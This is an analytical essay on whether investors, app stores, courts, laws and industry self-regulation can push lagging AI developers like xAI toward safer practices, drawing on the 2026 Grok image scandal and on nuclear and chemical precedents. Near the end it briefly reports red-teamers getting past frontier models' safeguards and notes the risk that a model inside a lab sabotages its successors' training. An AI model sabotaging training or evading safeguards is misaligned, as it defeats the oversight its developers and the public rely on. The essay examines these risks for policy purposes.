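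Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that socially conscious investors would need more than 80% of the market to have a significant effect. Heinkel and colleagues found a much lower figure, 20%, partly because theirs is only the point at which the first polluter reforms. To check their conclusion, Berk and van Binsbergen looked at companies that joined or left the index tracked by the world's largest social index fund, and found that the companies' share prices barely moved.

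Selling also has the drawback Hirschman saw in resignations. People who sell a careless company's shares for ethical reasons probably care more about its conduct than the buyers do, so the company is left with shareholders who are less likely to complain. Berk and van Binsbergen think ethical investors would do better to buy shares and vote them, or to pay for worthwhile projects that would lose money. Refusing to fund a profitable project achieves little because someone else will fund it.

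### When expensive capital makes things worse

Even if investors do charge laggards more for capital, the penalty could backfire. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, measured how companies' environmental impact changes when their cost of capital changes. Heavily polluting companies became dirtier when capital became more expensive, while clean companies hardly changed when it became cheaper. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, when a polluter's capital becomes one percentage point more expensive, the company tends to emit an extra 6.2 tonnes for every million dollars it earns in sales. Moving money from polluters to clean companies therefore raises the polluters' emissions and barely lowers those of the clean companies, which have little pollution left to cut.

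An AI developer that is short of money might similarly cancel tests that bring in no revenue, or release a model early to impress the next investors. But a shortage of money is unlikely to explain xAI's carelessness, since investors were offering the company more than it had asked for while Grok was producing the sexualised images.

The 6.2 tonnes are also per million dollars of sales, so a polluter that has to shrink may emit less in total even though it emits more per dollar of sales. Shrinking matters more in AI, because a laggard that can afford only half as many chips will probably train a weaker model, which is less useful to someone who wants to build a weapon. Expensive capital could therefore make a laggard less dangerous even while making it more careless.

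### How far the comparison with AI holds

Shares in AI developers probably move together, since they all depend on the same hopes about the technology. If so, an investor who doesn't mind weak safety practices can easily replace one who does, as with polluters.

But most of the research is about people who trade existing shares in listed companies, whereas AI developers have raised much of their money by selling new shares privately to a few large investors. If one of those investors pulls out, the developer may have to find several billion dollars elsewhere within weeks, which is a bigger problem than a slightly lower share price. However, only a handful of companies can build the most advanced models, so an investor who hopes to multiply its money by five is unlikely to turn one down over its safety framework.

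Investors also know much less about AI developers than about polluters. They can compare two power stations' emissions in tonnes, but nobody can give them the probability that a model will contribute to a catastrophe. They can estimate the cost of lawsuits and fines, so any discount they demand will mostly reflect product safety.

### xAI raised more than it wanted

xAI announced on 6 January 2026 that it had raised $20 billion, while X was full of the images and two days before Musk stopped celebrating Grok's growth. It had sought $15 billion. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk’s xAI*, puts the company's expected valuation at $230 billion. The investors included Nvidia, the fund manager Fidelity, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and Valor Equity Partners, according to TechCentral.ie's *XAI raises $20bn despite Grok controversy* (2026).

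This is a weaker test than it looks, because the images had been spreading for only about two weeks and the investors had probably done most of their checks by then. But they had months to notice that xAI had released Grok 4 without a safety report and then broken its own safety policy. Some also had other reasons to invest. Nvidia makes the chips in xAI's data centers, so part of its investment was likely to return as chip orders.

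Musk would have found it harder to earn one of his pay awards if investors had valued xAI lower because of poor safety. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, describes an award that xAI gave him in November 2025. He would receive shares as xAI's valuation passed a series of milestones from $213 billion to $1,313 billion, provided xAI also raised at least $2 billion from investors. The award was cancelled in March 2026, after SpaceX had bought xAI.

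SpaceX listed in June at about $1.77 trillion. Keith Snyder, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, estimates that xAI accounts for 71% of SpaceX's value (Osmonbekov, *Top analyst*, 2026). He could get close to the market's valuation only by assuming "almost comical growth for AI", and he was sceptical of the company's projections because Grok has few paying customers and faces stronger competitors. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) similarly attributes the price to hopes for growth and investors' deference to Musk.

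None of this rules out a discount. A more careful xAI might have raised $25 billion in January, or the same $20 billion at a higher valuation. But any discount was too small to stop xAI from getting all the money it wanted.

### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode "present heightened risks, including reputational harm". It lists the risks of nonconsensual images, a backlash from users or advertisers, and limits on where it can sell its products. Regulators could also make it restrict or drop these modes. It adds that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations, and that this has already happened.

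The law requires companies to disclose such risks, so SpaceX could warn that the modes were dangerous without planning to change anything. Still, the warning weakens any claim that investors didn't know about the images and the lawsuits, because anyone who read the prospectus before buying the shares knew about both.

SpaceX had also set aside $530 million for legal losses. *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, a WIRED report, notes that some of this could relate to complaints about Grok's images. Probably little or none of it does. The $530 million covers every legal loss that the whole group considered probable and could estimate at the end of December 2025, and the lawsuits over the images began only in January. Earlier, the European Commission had fined X €120 million over matters such as its misleading blue checkmarks, and a court had awarded a patent holder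 $172 million, including interest, against Twitter (now X). If SpaceX had provided for both in full, they would make up almost 60% of the total.

SpaceX doesn't break the total down by case, so the exact share for Grok is unknown. The total had fallen to $354 million in SpaceX's first quarterly report as a public company, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses*. The fall could reflect payments or revised estimates in the older cases, but it gives no sign that SpaceX had added a large sum for the images. Even the original $530 million was 0.03% of the company's value at listing.

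### One share for rockets and chatbots

When xAI was independent, investors could refuse to fund it or demand a lower share price. Since it combined with SpaceX in February 2026, they have had to invest in all of SpaceX or not at all. The figures for 2025 come from the prospectus, which reports the companies as if they had already been combined.

| SpaceX segment, 2025 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Capital spending |
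|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets | $4.1 billion | −$0.7 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Connectivity, mostly Starlink | $11.4 billion | +$4.4 billion | $4.2 billion |
| AI, including X | $3.2 billion | −$6.4 billion | $12.7 billion |

xAI's combination with SpaceX makes a discount very hard to see. If investors thought xAI was worth 10% less because of its safety record, the discount would be $23 billion at January's valuation, or 1.3% of SpaceX's value at listing. If Snyder is right that xAI makes up 71% of the company, the discount would be about 7%. The company's market value rose by roughly 13%, to around $2 trillion, by 15 June. A discount of either size would be hard to pick out among much larger disagreements about what SpaceX is worth.

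The combination also weakens any penalty that exists. Starlink's profits can help pay for Grok, and lenders can look to the whole company for repayment. SpaceX owed $29.1 billion at the end of March. An investor who dislikes Grok but wants to own the dominant rocket company has to own both.

Shareholders can't do much about it from inside the company, either. Musk's special shares carry ten votes each and let him choose most of the board. Berk and van Binsbergen advise ethical investors to buy shares and vote them, but that would do little to change SpaceX, however many shares they buy.

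In the week SpaceX published its prospectus, several nonprofits warned investors that xAI's weak safety practices could cost them money, according to WIRED. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group questioned in a letter whether SpaceX had considered testing xAI's assets for a loss of value. This approach is sensible because even investors who don't care about strangers want to know whether the company has overpaid. But the listing went ahead, and an accounting test would detect weak safety only if it had already cost xAI money.

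### Moonshot needs investors and Meta mostly doesn't

Moonshot is more exposed to investors than xAI is now. It planned to raise $3 billion in Hong Kong, equal to ten years of revenue at its June 2026 rate. Foreign investors worried about American sanctions could have demanded a lower price. But Moonshot's existing backers are unlikely to press it over safety. Alibaba develops laggard models of its own, and China Mobile is state-owned, so it probably cares more about displeasing the government than about a bad grade from an American nonprofit.

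Meta pays for its models largely with advertising revenue. If investors refused to buy its shares because of its AI safety record, the share price might fall, but Meta could keep building data centers with that revenue. The lower price would mainly affect staff pay, part of which is in shares, and acquisitions that Meta pays for in shares. Mark Zuckerberg also controls most of the votes, so other shareholders can't outvote him. Meta could ignore quite a few refusals before it had to change its plans, while Moonshot would need to replace each investor that refused.

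Premise 1, that laggards have their own separate funders, is therefore mostly false for large listed companies, because the same big funds can own shares in almost all of them. For these companies, the argument rests instead on premise 2, as there is little sign that the shared funders charge laggards more.

### The leaders pay a laggard

Some of SpaceX's money now comes from Anthropic, one of the leaders. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity until May 2029, with lower payments at first, for a total of nearly $45 billion. At the full rate, 16 months of payments equal the amount xAI raised from all its investors in January.

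Google rents capacity too. Lange reports that the first phase of SpaceX's contracts with such customers brought in $1.6 billion of the AI segment's $2.56 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The segment lost $1.3 billion that quarter, although it made its first profit on an adjusted measure that leaves out costs such as the wear on its chips.

Anthropic pays $15 billion a year, more than SpaceX's AI segment spent on capital projects in 2025. But SpaceX spent $15.8 billion on AI computing in the second quarter of 2026 alone, so the rent covers only part of the expansion. Much of that expansion is for tenants, and Musk expects to use "maybe 10%" of the computing power for training Grok.

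It is hard to say whether the rent helps xAI catch up. A chip that runs Claude can't train Grok at the same time, so in the short run the deal moves computing power from a laggard to a leader. Anthropic can then serve more customers without a price increase that might send some of them to cheaper laggards. Over a few years the effect could reverse. SpaceX claims that new computing capacity pays for itself in less than a year. If so, the rent on one set of chips can soon buy another, and SpaceX can keep some of the new chips for Grok.

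If Anthropic had turned SpaceX down, another company might have taken the capacity at a similar price. In that case Anthropic's money makes little difference to xAI's budget, for the same reason that refusing to fund a profitable project rarely stops it. But there can't be many other tenants able to pay $15 billion a year, which weakens the argument.

### Could Anthropic use the contract as leverage?

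Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic can threaten to leave. Suppose it demanded that xAI test its models more carefully, at a cost of $100 million a year. If Anthropic left and SpaceX took two months to find a new tenant at the same price, SpaceX would lose $2.5 billion. On those numbers, SpaceX should agree to the tests, even if it is confident of replacing Anthropic quickly.

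The threat has to be believable, though. Anthropic rents the capacity because it needs it, and if it left, it would have to move a large part of its work to other data centers within three months. Competitors would gladly take any customers it couldn't serve in the meantime. SpaceX can also give notice first. The contract could therefore make Anthropic more reluctant to criticise xAI in public, which would weaken the race to the top, because that relies on outsiders noticing who is careless.

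There is no sign that Anthropic has tried to use this leverage. The prospectus passage quoted in Willison (2026) gives the price, length and notice period, but contains nothing about safety. According to the passage, SpaceX was training Grok 5 at COLOSSUS II, one of the two sites where Anthropic rents capacity. A tenant could in principle ask its landlord for an outside safety test before each release, much as some companies ask their suppliers to meet labour standards. Anthropic would have been in the best position to ask before it signed.

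Money began to flow the other way in October. Musk announced that Grok Bot, SpaceX's agent for office tasks, would use the best model for each job, including Claude Opus 5.5. He didn't say which jobs would go to which model (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*).

Using Claude may make Grok Bot safer without making xAI more careful. When Claude handles a task, its training determines what it refuses, and Anthropic can set conditions for its use. Anthropic could also withdraw access, but that would be a much weaker threat than leaving the data centers, because SpaceX could send the tasks to another company's model or back to Grok. Business customers who would have avoided Grok might now buy Grok Bot because it uses Claude, and SpaceX could spend its share of the revenue on training the next Grok.

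## App stores, courts, laws and shared reputation

In January 2026, Apple threatened to drop the Grok app. Apple would have lost very little by doing so, whereas Anthropic would lose a lot by leaving SpaceX's data centers. Apple's threat didn't depend on xAI's own users, staff or investors, so it could have worked even if none of them cared about safety. This counts against premise 4, the claim that no such pressure crosses over to the laggards.

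### Apple's threat to remove Grok

Apple is a gatekeeper because many developers depend on it to reach users. During the image scandal, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. They wrote that ignoring X's behaviour "would make a mockery of your moderation practices" (Office of Senator Wyden, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Apple replied on 30 January in a private letter, which NBC News later obtained.

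According to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple told the senators that it had found both apps in violation of its rules and demanded a plan for better moderation. It rejected the first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". It judged the next version of X substantially fixed, but it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. After more changes, Apple approved Grok as substantially improved.

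Apple is the only source for this account, and it was writing to senators who had accused it of doing nothing. The reports also don't date the rejections or list what changed between versions. The Next Web credits Apple's demands for the restrictions that xAI announced that month, such as limiting image editing to paying users. Apple's demands may explain some of those restrictions, but several governments were demanding much the same thing.

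Apple probably made more difference to the separate Grok app, because it could refuse to approve the app. In mid-January, X said it would stop Grok from making images of people in revealing clothing wherever the law prohibits them. *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*, by Landers, Cuevas and Craig, reported that this had not stopped the standalone tool. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, couldn't investigate that tool for producing illegal images, because the country's online safety law doesn't cover images a chatbot makes in private, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

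The version Apple approved was still far from safe. In April, NBC News documented dozens of new sexualised images from the previous month, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. There were far fewer than in January, but some users had found ways to put women in towels, sports bras or skintight costumes.

### Why an app store can act when users don't

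Grok became more popular while the senators were complaining about it. It rose from 44th to 4th place in Apple's store within about two weeks, and from 62nd to 13th in Google's, according to Molla's *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google’s app store rankings*. Most people who hated the images had probably never used Grok, so they had no subscription to cancel. But many of them owned iPhones, and Apple has to care what they think. A gatekeeper that serves everybody can pass on pressure from people the laggard would otherwise ignore.

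In the earlier example with 200 customers, sorting left the laggard with only ten concerned customers, worth $100, so it didn't spend $300 on safety. Suppose half of its 100 customers reach it through one app store. Removal from the store would cost it $500, even if none of those 50 people cares about safety. If spending the $300 would prevent removal, the laggard should do so when it thinks the chance of removal without that spending is above 60%.

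Apple's record makes that chance hard to judge. Molla notes that Apple removed the social network Tumblr in 2018 over sexualised images of children, and that both stores have since removed smaller AI apps. But the Office of Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) cites an investigation that found dozens of apps in the two stores for undressing people in photographs. Musk could also have presented Grok's removal as further evidence in his 2025 lawsuit against Apple, in which he alleged that the company favoured ChatGPT in its store.

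App stores are also badly placed to judge catastrophic risks. Apple's reviewers can ask Grok for a picture and look at the result, but they would need specialists to find out whether Grok gives useful help with a pathogen. They also can't tell from an app how well xAI protects its model from theft.

Most of this pressure stops working once weights are published, because people who have copies don't need an app store or a download site. Gatekeepers have more power before a release, when the developer still wants something from them. For instance, if Microsoft, Amazon and Google required safety tests before hosting Kimi, Moonshot might run the tests to get the revenue. But it could also publish the weights anyway and give up the hosting deals.

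### How governments responded to Grok

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did the same a day later (Berry, 2026, *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images*). Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). California's attorney general opened another on 14 January and sent xAI a cease and desist letter two days later (Axios, 2026, *California orders Musk's xAI to stop allowing fake sexualized images of minors*). On 23 January, more than 30 attorneys general from both parties demanded further action and wanted every X user to be able to decide whether Grok could edit their content (D.C. Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*).

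The table sets each known change in the product beside the pressure that came shortly before it.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Pressure beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Grok's account on X makes images only for paying users | Press coverage and enquiries from Ofcom and other authorities |
| 14 January | X says Grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothing | Blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia, Ofcom's investigation, and California's on the same day |
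| By 21 January | xAI promises the Philippines that it will remove certain tools | The Philippines blocks Grok on 16 January |
| By 30 January | The Grok app improves enough for Apple to approve it | Two rejections and a threat of removal |
| By 19 March | Grok's app and website make images only for paying users | Three teenagers sue on 16 March, and a Dutch court holds a hearing |
| By 14 October | X blocks pornography more consistently for users who haven't proved their age | Ofcom finds that some of them can still see it |

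The January changes came after so many complaints that nobody can say which one mattered most. The October change is easier to explain. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Ofcom found a specific fault and X fixed it, so the regulator narrowed its investigation to illegal content and the handling of complaints. DeepSeek's dispute with South Korea's privacy regulator followed much the same pattern.

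The national bans were quick, but officials lifted them in return for very little. The Philippines restored access after five days and Indonesia after about three weeks. Malaysia had said X and xAI would have to prove they had safeguards in place. Officials met X on 21 January and lifted the restriction two days later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Communications and Multimedia Commission lifted temporary restriction on access to Grok application*. The scepticism in Engadget's *Malaysia lifts ban on Grok after taking X at its word* was justified, since Grok was still making these images in early February.

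A Dutch court was harder to satisfy. On 26 March it prohibited Grok from generating images that undress Dutch residents without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). xAI had argued that it couldn't stop all abuse and shouldn't be penalised for what malicious users did. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the court saw good reason to doubt that xAI's January measures worked, and that it capped the penalty at €10 million. SpaceX's AI segment spent about that much on capital projects every eight hours in 2025. The court also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while Grok could still make such images, which is a much more serious threat than the penalty.

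Offlimits, the Dutch nonprofit that brought the case, argues that the ruling in effect applies worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photograph lives. xAI doesn't seem to have treated it that way, since people were still making sexual deepfakes with Grok in June.

Even so, outside pressure led xAI to change the product several times in a few weeks, while the number of users was rising. So premise 4 is false for xAI's product safety, although the pressure only reduced the harm.

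### Suits by American states

The lawsuits have been slower. Baltimore sued xAI in March under its consumer protection law (GigaLaw, *Baltimore Sues xAI, Alleges Grok Chatbot Violates Consumer Protection Law*). Virginia and Oregon brought similar cases on 23 November, nearly eleven months after the scandal began. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes Virginia's claim that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". Virginia also alleges that restricting images to paying users didn't stop the abuse and "simply made that generation profitable". The company replied that it had tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok.

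New Mexico sued xAI and Musk personally on 1 December, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026). The state alleges that Grok made dozens of sexualised images of adults and children in New Mexico, and that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the defendants. No court has ruled on these claims. Suing Musk himself makes some sense as a way to change xAI, because he has voting control and other shareholders can't force him to change it.

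New Mexico is seeking $5,000 for each willful violation and any profits from the conduct, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). The size of the penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 100 images, the penalty would be $500,000, a negligible amount for SpaceX. If it instead counted 100,000 misled users, the penalty would be $500 million, close to everything SpaceX had set aside for legal losses before its listing.

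Consumer protection law is an odd tool for this purpose because it mainly covers how a company treats its customers, and the people in the images often weren't customers. Virginia addresses this problem partly by arguing that the companies misrepresented their safeguards. That argument works best against a developer that promises to be careful. It would be harder to accuse a laggard of deception if it openly advertised a model with no restrictions, though other laws could still apply to the images.

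xAI has also gone to court itself. On 14 July it sued a user whom it accuses of making child sexual abuse material with Grok, as Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, reported. Two weeks later it sued Minnesota's attorney general over a new state law against nudification, meaning the use of AI to undress people in pictures. Griffith (2026), in *Elon Musk’s AI company sues Minnesota Attorney General Ellison over nudification ban*, covered that case. Both suits fit xAI's position that the blame lies with people who misuse the tool.

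European regulators face political resistance too. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that in September the US Justice Department backed X's attempt to annul its €120 million European fine. That fine was unrelated to Grok's images, but the European Commission may face similar resistance if it penalises X over them. The Commission had not decided the case over the images by 3 December. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X had filed three annual reports on the risks of its platform without assessing Grok as one of them. One of the reports rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

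### Which developers the new safety laws cover

None of these cases is about catastrophic risks. Several newer laws are, and they apply to a developer whatever its customers think.

| Law | Revenue test | Computing test | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Over $500 million a year for the full duties | Over 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over $500 million a year | Over 10²⁶ operations | January 2027 |
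| Illinois's SB 315 | Over $500 million a year | Over 10²⁶ operations | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | None | Over 10²⁵ operations for the strictest duties | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

The operations are the calculations a developer uses to train a model. California counts those used in later fine-tuning as well as in the first round of training. A developer that passes the computing test but not the revenue test still has to report serious incidents and publish basic information about its new models. Developers that pass both tests must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's law requires these larger developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's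 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The timing of xAI's framework suggests that the company expected California's law to cover it. Meta and Alibaba easily pass the revenue test, though they don't publish enough about their training to show whether they pass the computing test. Moonshot's annualized revenue was only $300 million in June. California could in principle apply its law to a foreign developer that offers a model there, but it would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets.

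The EU's rules apply to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever it is based, and publishing the weights for free can count as doing so. Open models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose what the law calls systemic risk. The EU presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add models trained with fewer operations because of their abilities.

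The EU's rules may also explain part of Mistral's bad grade. In 2025 the company signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which commits developers of the riskiest models to write a safety framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office. They don't always have to publish it in full, so Mistral might have a framework that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers couldn't see. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

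### The problem with a threshold of 10²⁶

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. His article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also attributes most of the recent growth in models' abilities to better algorithms.

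So a developer can build one of the world's best models without reaching the American threshold. California's law would still cover Anthropic if it had trained even one model above the threshold, because the duty to have a framework falls on the developer. But the law requires a report before release only for models above the threshold, which could exclude some of the most capable ones. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. A laggard that stayed below the threshold might not, and if it had never trained a larger model, the law would not apply to it.

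Chinese developers are the most likely to escape the laws' computing thresholds, because American export controls have pushed them to use less computing power. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. Newer Chinese models are larger, but they could take ten times as much computation to train as V3 and still fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶.

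Legislators can fix this. California's law requires a state department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027. Legislators could lower the threshold, but the law would then also cover many harmless models. A test of what a model can do would be more precise, but someone would have to run it before knowing whether the law applied.

Even the developers these laws cover have a lot of freedom. California mostly requires them to say what they will do and then do it, without setting a minimum level of safety, so a laggard can comply by writing a weak framework and following it. The law does let the state punish a company that breaks its own policy, as xAI did in August 2025.

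### When one accident hurts every developer

If a careless developer's model helped cause a disaster, the public might turn against all AI companies. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, compares this to the accident at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted in March 1979. The risk of such a backlash would give the leaders a financial reason to care about the laggards' safety.

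Suppose an accident at a laggard would cost the industry $1 billion in lost business. The leader would lose $400 million, the laggard $100 million and other companies the rest. A $30 million precaution at the laggard would make the accident ten percentage points less likely. That would save the laggard $10 million on average, so it wouldn't pay for the precaution. But the precaution would save the leader $40 million on average, so the leader would benefit even if it paid the full $30 million. If two leaders each stood to lose $200 million, the precaution would save each only $20 million, and neither would pay for it alone. Trout calls this a collective action problem.

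This idea is in some tension with the race to the top. Reputational penalties require people to tell careful developers from careless ones, and if people can do that, a laggard's bad reputation doesn't spread to the leaders. The better Anthropic gets at convincing people that it is different, the less it loses from an accident at xAI, and it might even gain customers.

The Grok scandal doesn't seem to have hurt the other chatbots, since American downloads of the leading apps peaked in March, two months later. But it contributed to the EU's ban on nudification tools, which took effect in the first week of December 2026 and applies to all developers. The ban is a small burden for the leading developers, who mostly refused such requests already, but a law passed in a panic after a pathogen release could burden them far more.

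### How nuclear operators policed one another

American electricity companies responded to Three Mile Island by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979. Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other companies, visit every plant about once every two years, watch the staff at work and grade the plant. The public doesn't see the grades, but the institute presents them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, so those whose plants are badly run have to face their peers. The industry's insurer, which the companies own jointly, also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

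Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. The government also tightened its own rules after the accident, so we can't credit the whole drop to the inspections.

Peer pressure sometimes needed help from the government. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, whose managers resisted the institute's criticism for years. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then pressed the owner's board, and the company's top executives left. The institute's inspectors had known about the bad management all along, but the owner acted only after the regulator used its power to close the plant.

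### What happened in the chemical industry

The chemical industry tried something similar without inspections or penalties. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. In the late 1980s the main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. At first, no outsider had to check whether members followed the codes.

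*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. It used government records of toxic emissions from more than 3,000 plants between 1987 and 1996, giving more weight to more poisonous chemicals. It then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for a plant of its size and industry.

Members didn't improve any faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Heavier polluters were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox argue that without penalties, a careless company can join, benefit from the reputation other members have earned and change very little.

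Membership may have done more to reduce accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that Responsible Care made accidents at members' plants about two-thirds less likely. That fits the idea of a shared reputation, because an explosion makes the news and embarrasses the whole industry, whereas few people notice if a plant's yearly emissions are slightly too high. AI developers might likewise help one another avoid headlines while neglecting precautions that nobody sees.

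### Could AI developers do the same?

| Condition | US nuclear power | Responsible Care in the 1990s | AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One accident hurts the whole industry | Yes | Yes | Probably, if it is bad enough |
| Companies don't compete for customers | Mostly true at first | No | No |
| Peers inspect one another | Yes | No | No |
| Somebody can punish a company that fails | Yes | Hardly | Only for some harms |
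| Every dangerous company belongs | Yes | No | No |

Competition is a serious obstacle to AI developers inspecting one another. In 1979 most electricity companies had a local monopoly, so an engineer from one could walk through another's control room without learning anything that would win customers. An Anthropic engineer who inspected xAI's training runs would learn some of its most valuable secrets. Independent inspectors could do the job, but they would need to understand the technology, and most people who understand it work for a developer or hope to. Leading developers already have an association, the Frontier Model Forum, but its founders set it up to share research and good practice rather than to inspect one another.

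Nuclear operators also couldn't leave, because each one needed a licence and had a plant that it couldn't move to another country. If American developers started a strict inspection scheme, DeepSeek could ignore it and keep publishing weights that Americans can download. An accident with one of DeepSeek's models could still hurt the American companies' reputations, so those companies would be paying for a scheme that left out some of the developers they worried about.

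Insurance could supply the missing penalty for carelessness, at least in the United States. Trout proposes that the law require major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one mutual company like the nuclear industry's. He doesn't expect such a company to form unless the government requires it. The insurer would have a reason to inspect its members and charge careless ones more. Trout thinks insurers can help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, because ordinary market pressure is weakest there. His proposal would also stop a developer from setting up its own insurer, which might not examine its owner closely. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea.

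As a smaller first step, Anthropic and Google could jointly ask for an outside test of Grok when they renew their computing contracts with SpaceX. SpaceX would find it harder to replace two large customers than one. But competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on when they will refuse to do business with another rival, so their lawyers would probably want the government's approval first.

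## How much the least careful developers matter

An outside test of Grok would matter much more if xAI were a main source of danger than if it were a minor one. Premise 5 is that the laggards' practices most need to change. Whether that is true depends on how each developer's carelessness adds to the total risk.

### The lowest dike and the strongest model

Gleave, the head of the research group FAR.AI, expressed the weakest-link view in his *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, warning that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model". He was thinking especially of misuse, because people who want to do harm will look for the model that is easiest to abuse.

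The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) analysed problems like this in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*. He imagined a round island where each citizen owns a slice of land and builds the dike along its shore. The sea comes in over the lowest dike, so building higher than that protects nobody. Hirshleifer was fairly optimistic about such cases, because the owner of the lowest dike gets flooded too and so has good reason to raise it. But if one owner doesn't believe in floods, his neighbours have no reason to build higher than he does.

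On the capability-weighted view, the strongest developers matter most even if they are fairly careful, because more capable models do more damage when their safeguards fail. The table applies both views to four invented developers.

| Developer | Chance that safeguards fail | Damage if they fail | Expected damage | Weakest-link rank | Capability-weighted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader A | 10% | 100 | 10 | 4th | 1st |
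| Leader B | 15% | 50 | 7.5 | 3rd | 2nd |
| Laggard C | 40% | 15 | 6 | 2nd | 3rd |
| Laggard D | 90% | 2 | 1.8 | 1st | 4th |

The developers rank in opposite orders under the two views. Measured by expected damage, Leader A matters more, because it could prevent 5 units of damage by halving its failure rate, while Laggard D could prevent only 1.8 by becoming perfectly safe.

But suppose an attacker wants to do a job that only A, B and C's models can do. He will try C first, and A's improvement won't affect him. D's model doesn't help him, however careless D is. So the weakest link is the least safe model that is good enough for the job. Gleave similarly argues that developers need to secure every model above some absolute threshold of danger. That threshold might rise as society gets better at defending itself, but it shouldn't rise just because somebody has released a stronger model.

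### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

The weakest-link view fits misuse best. It applies even more strongly to open-weight models, because an attacker can keep using an old copy after the developer releases a safer one.

The leaders' safeguards have also had weaknesses. In 2025, within a week or two of starting to test Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, Gleave's team found tricks that got past both models' safeguards, even for blatantly harmful questions. A skilled attacker may therefore have gained less than a casual one by using a laggard's model instead.

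The total number of ordinary accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, depends heavily on how many people use each product, so neither view is quite right for them. If a leader has 100 million users and one serious accident per million users, it causes 100 accidents. A laggard with ten times the accident rate but only 5 million users causes 50.

The capability-weighted view fits loss of control better. A model that can't plan an attack on a computer network is unlikely to break out of one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the near-term danger of sabotage is probably greatest inside major AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors.

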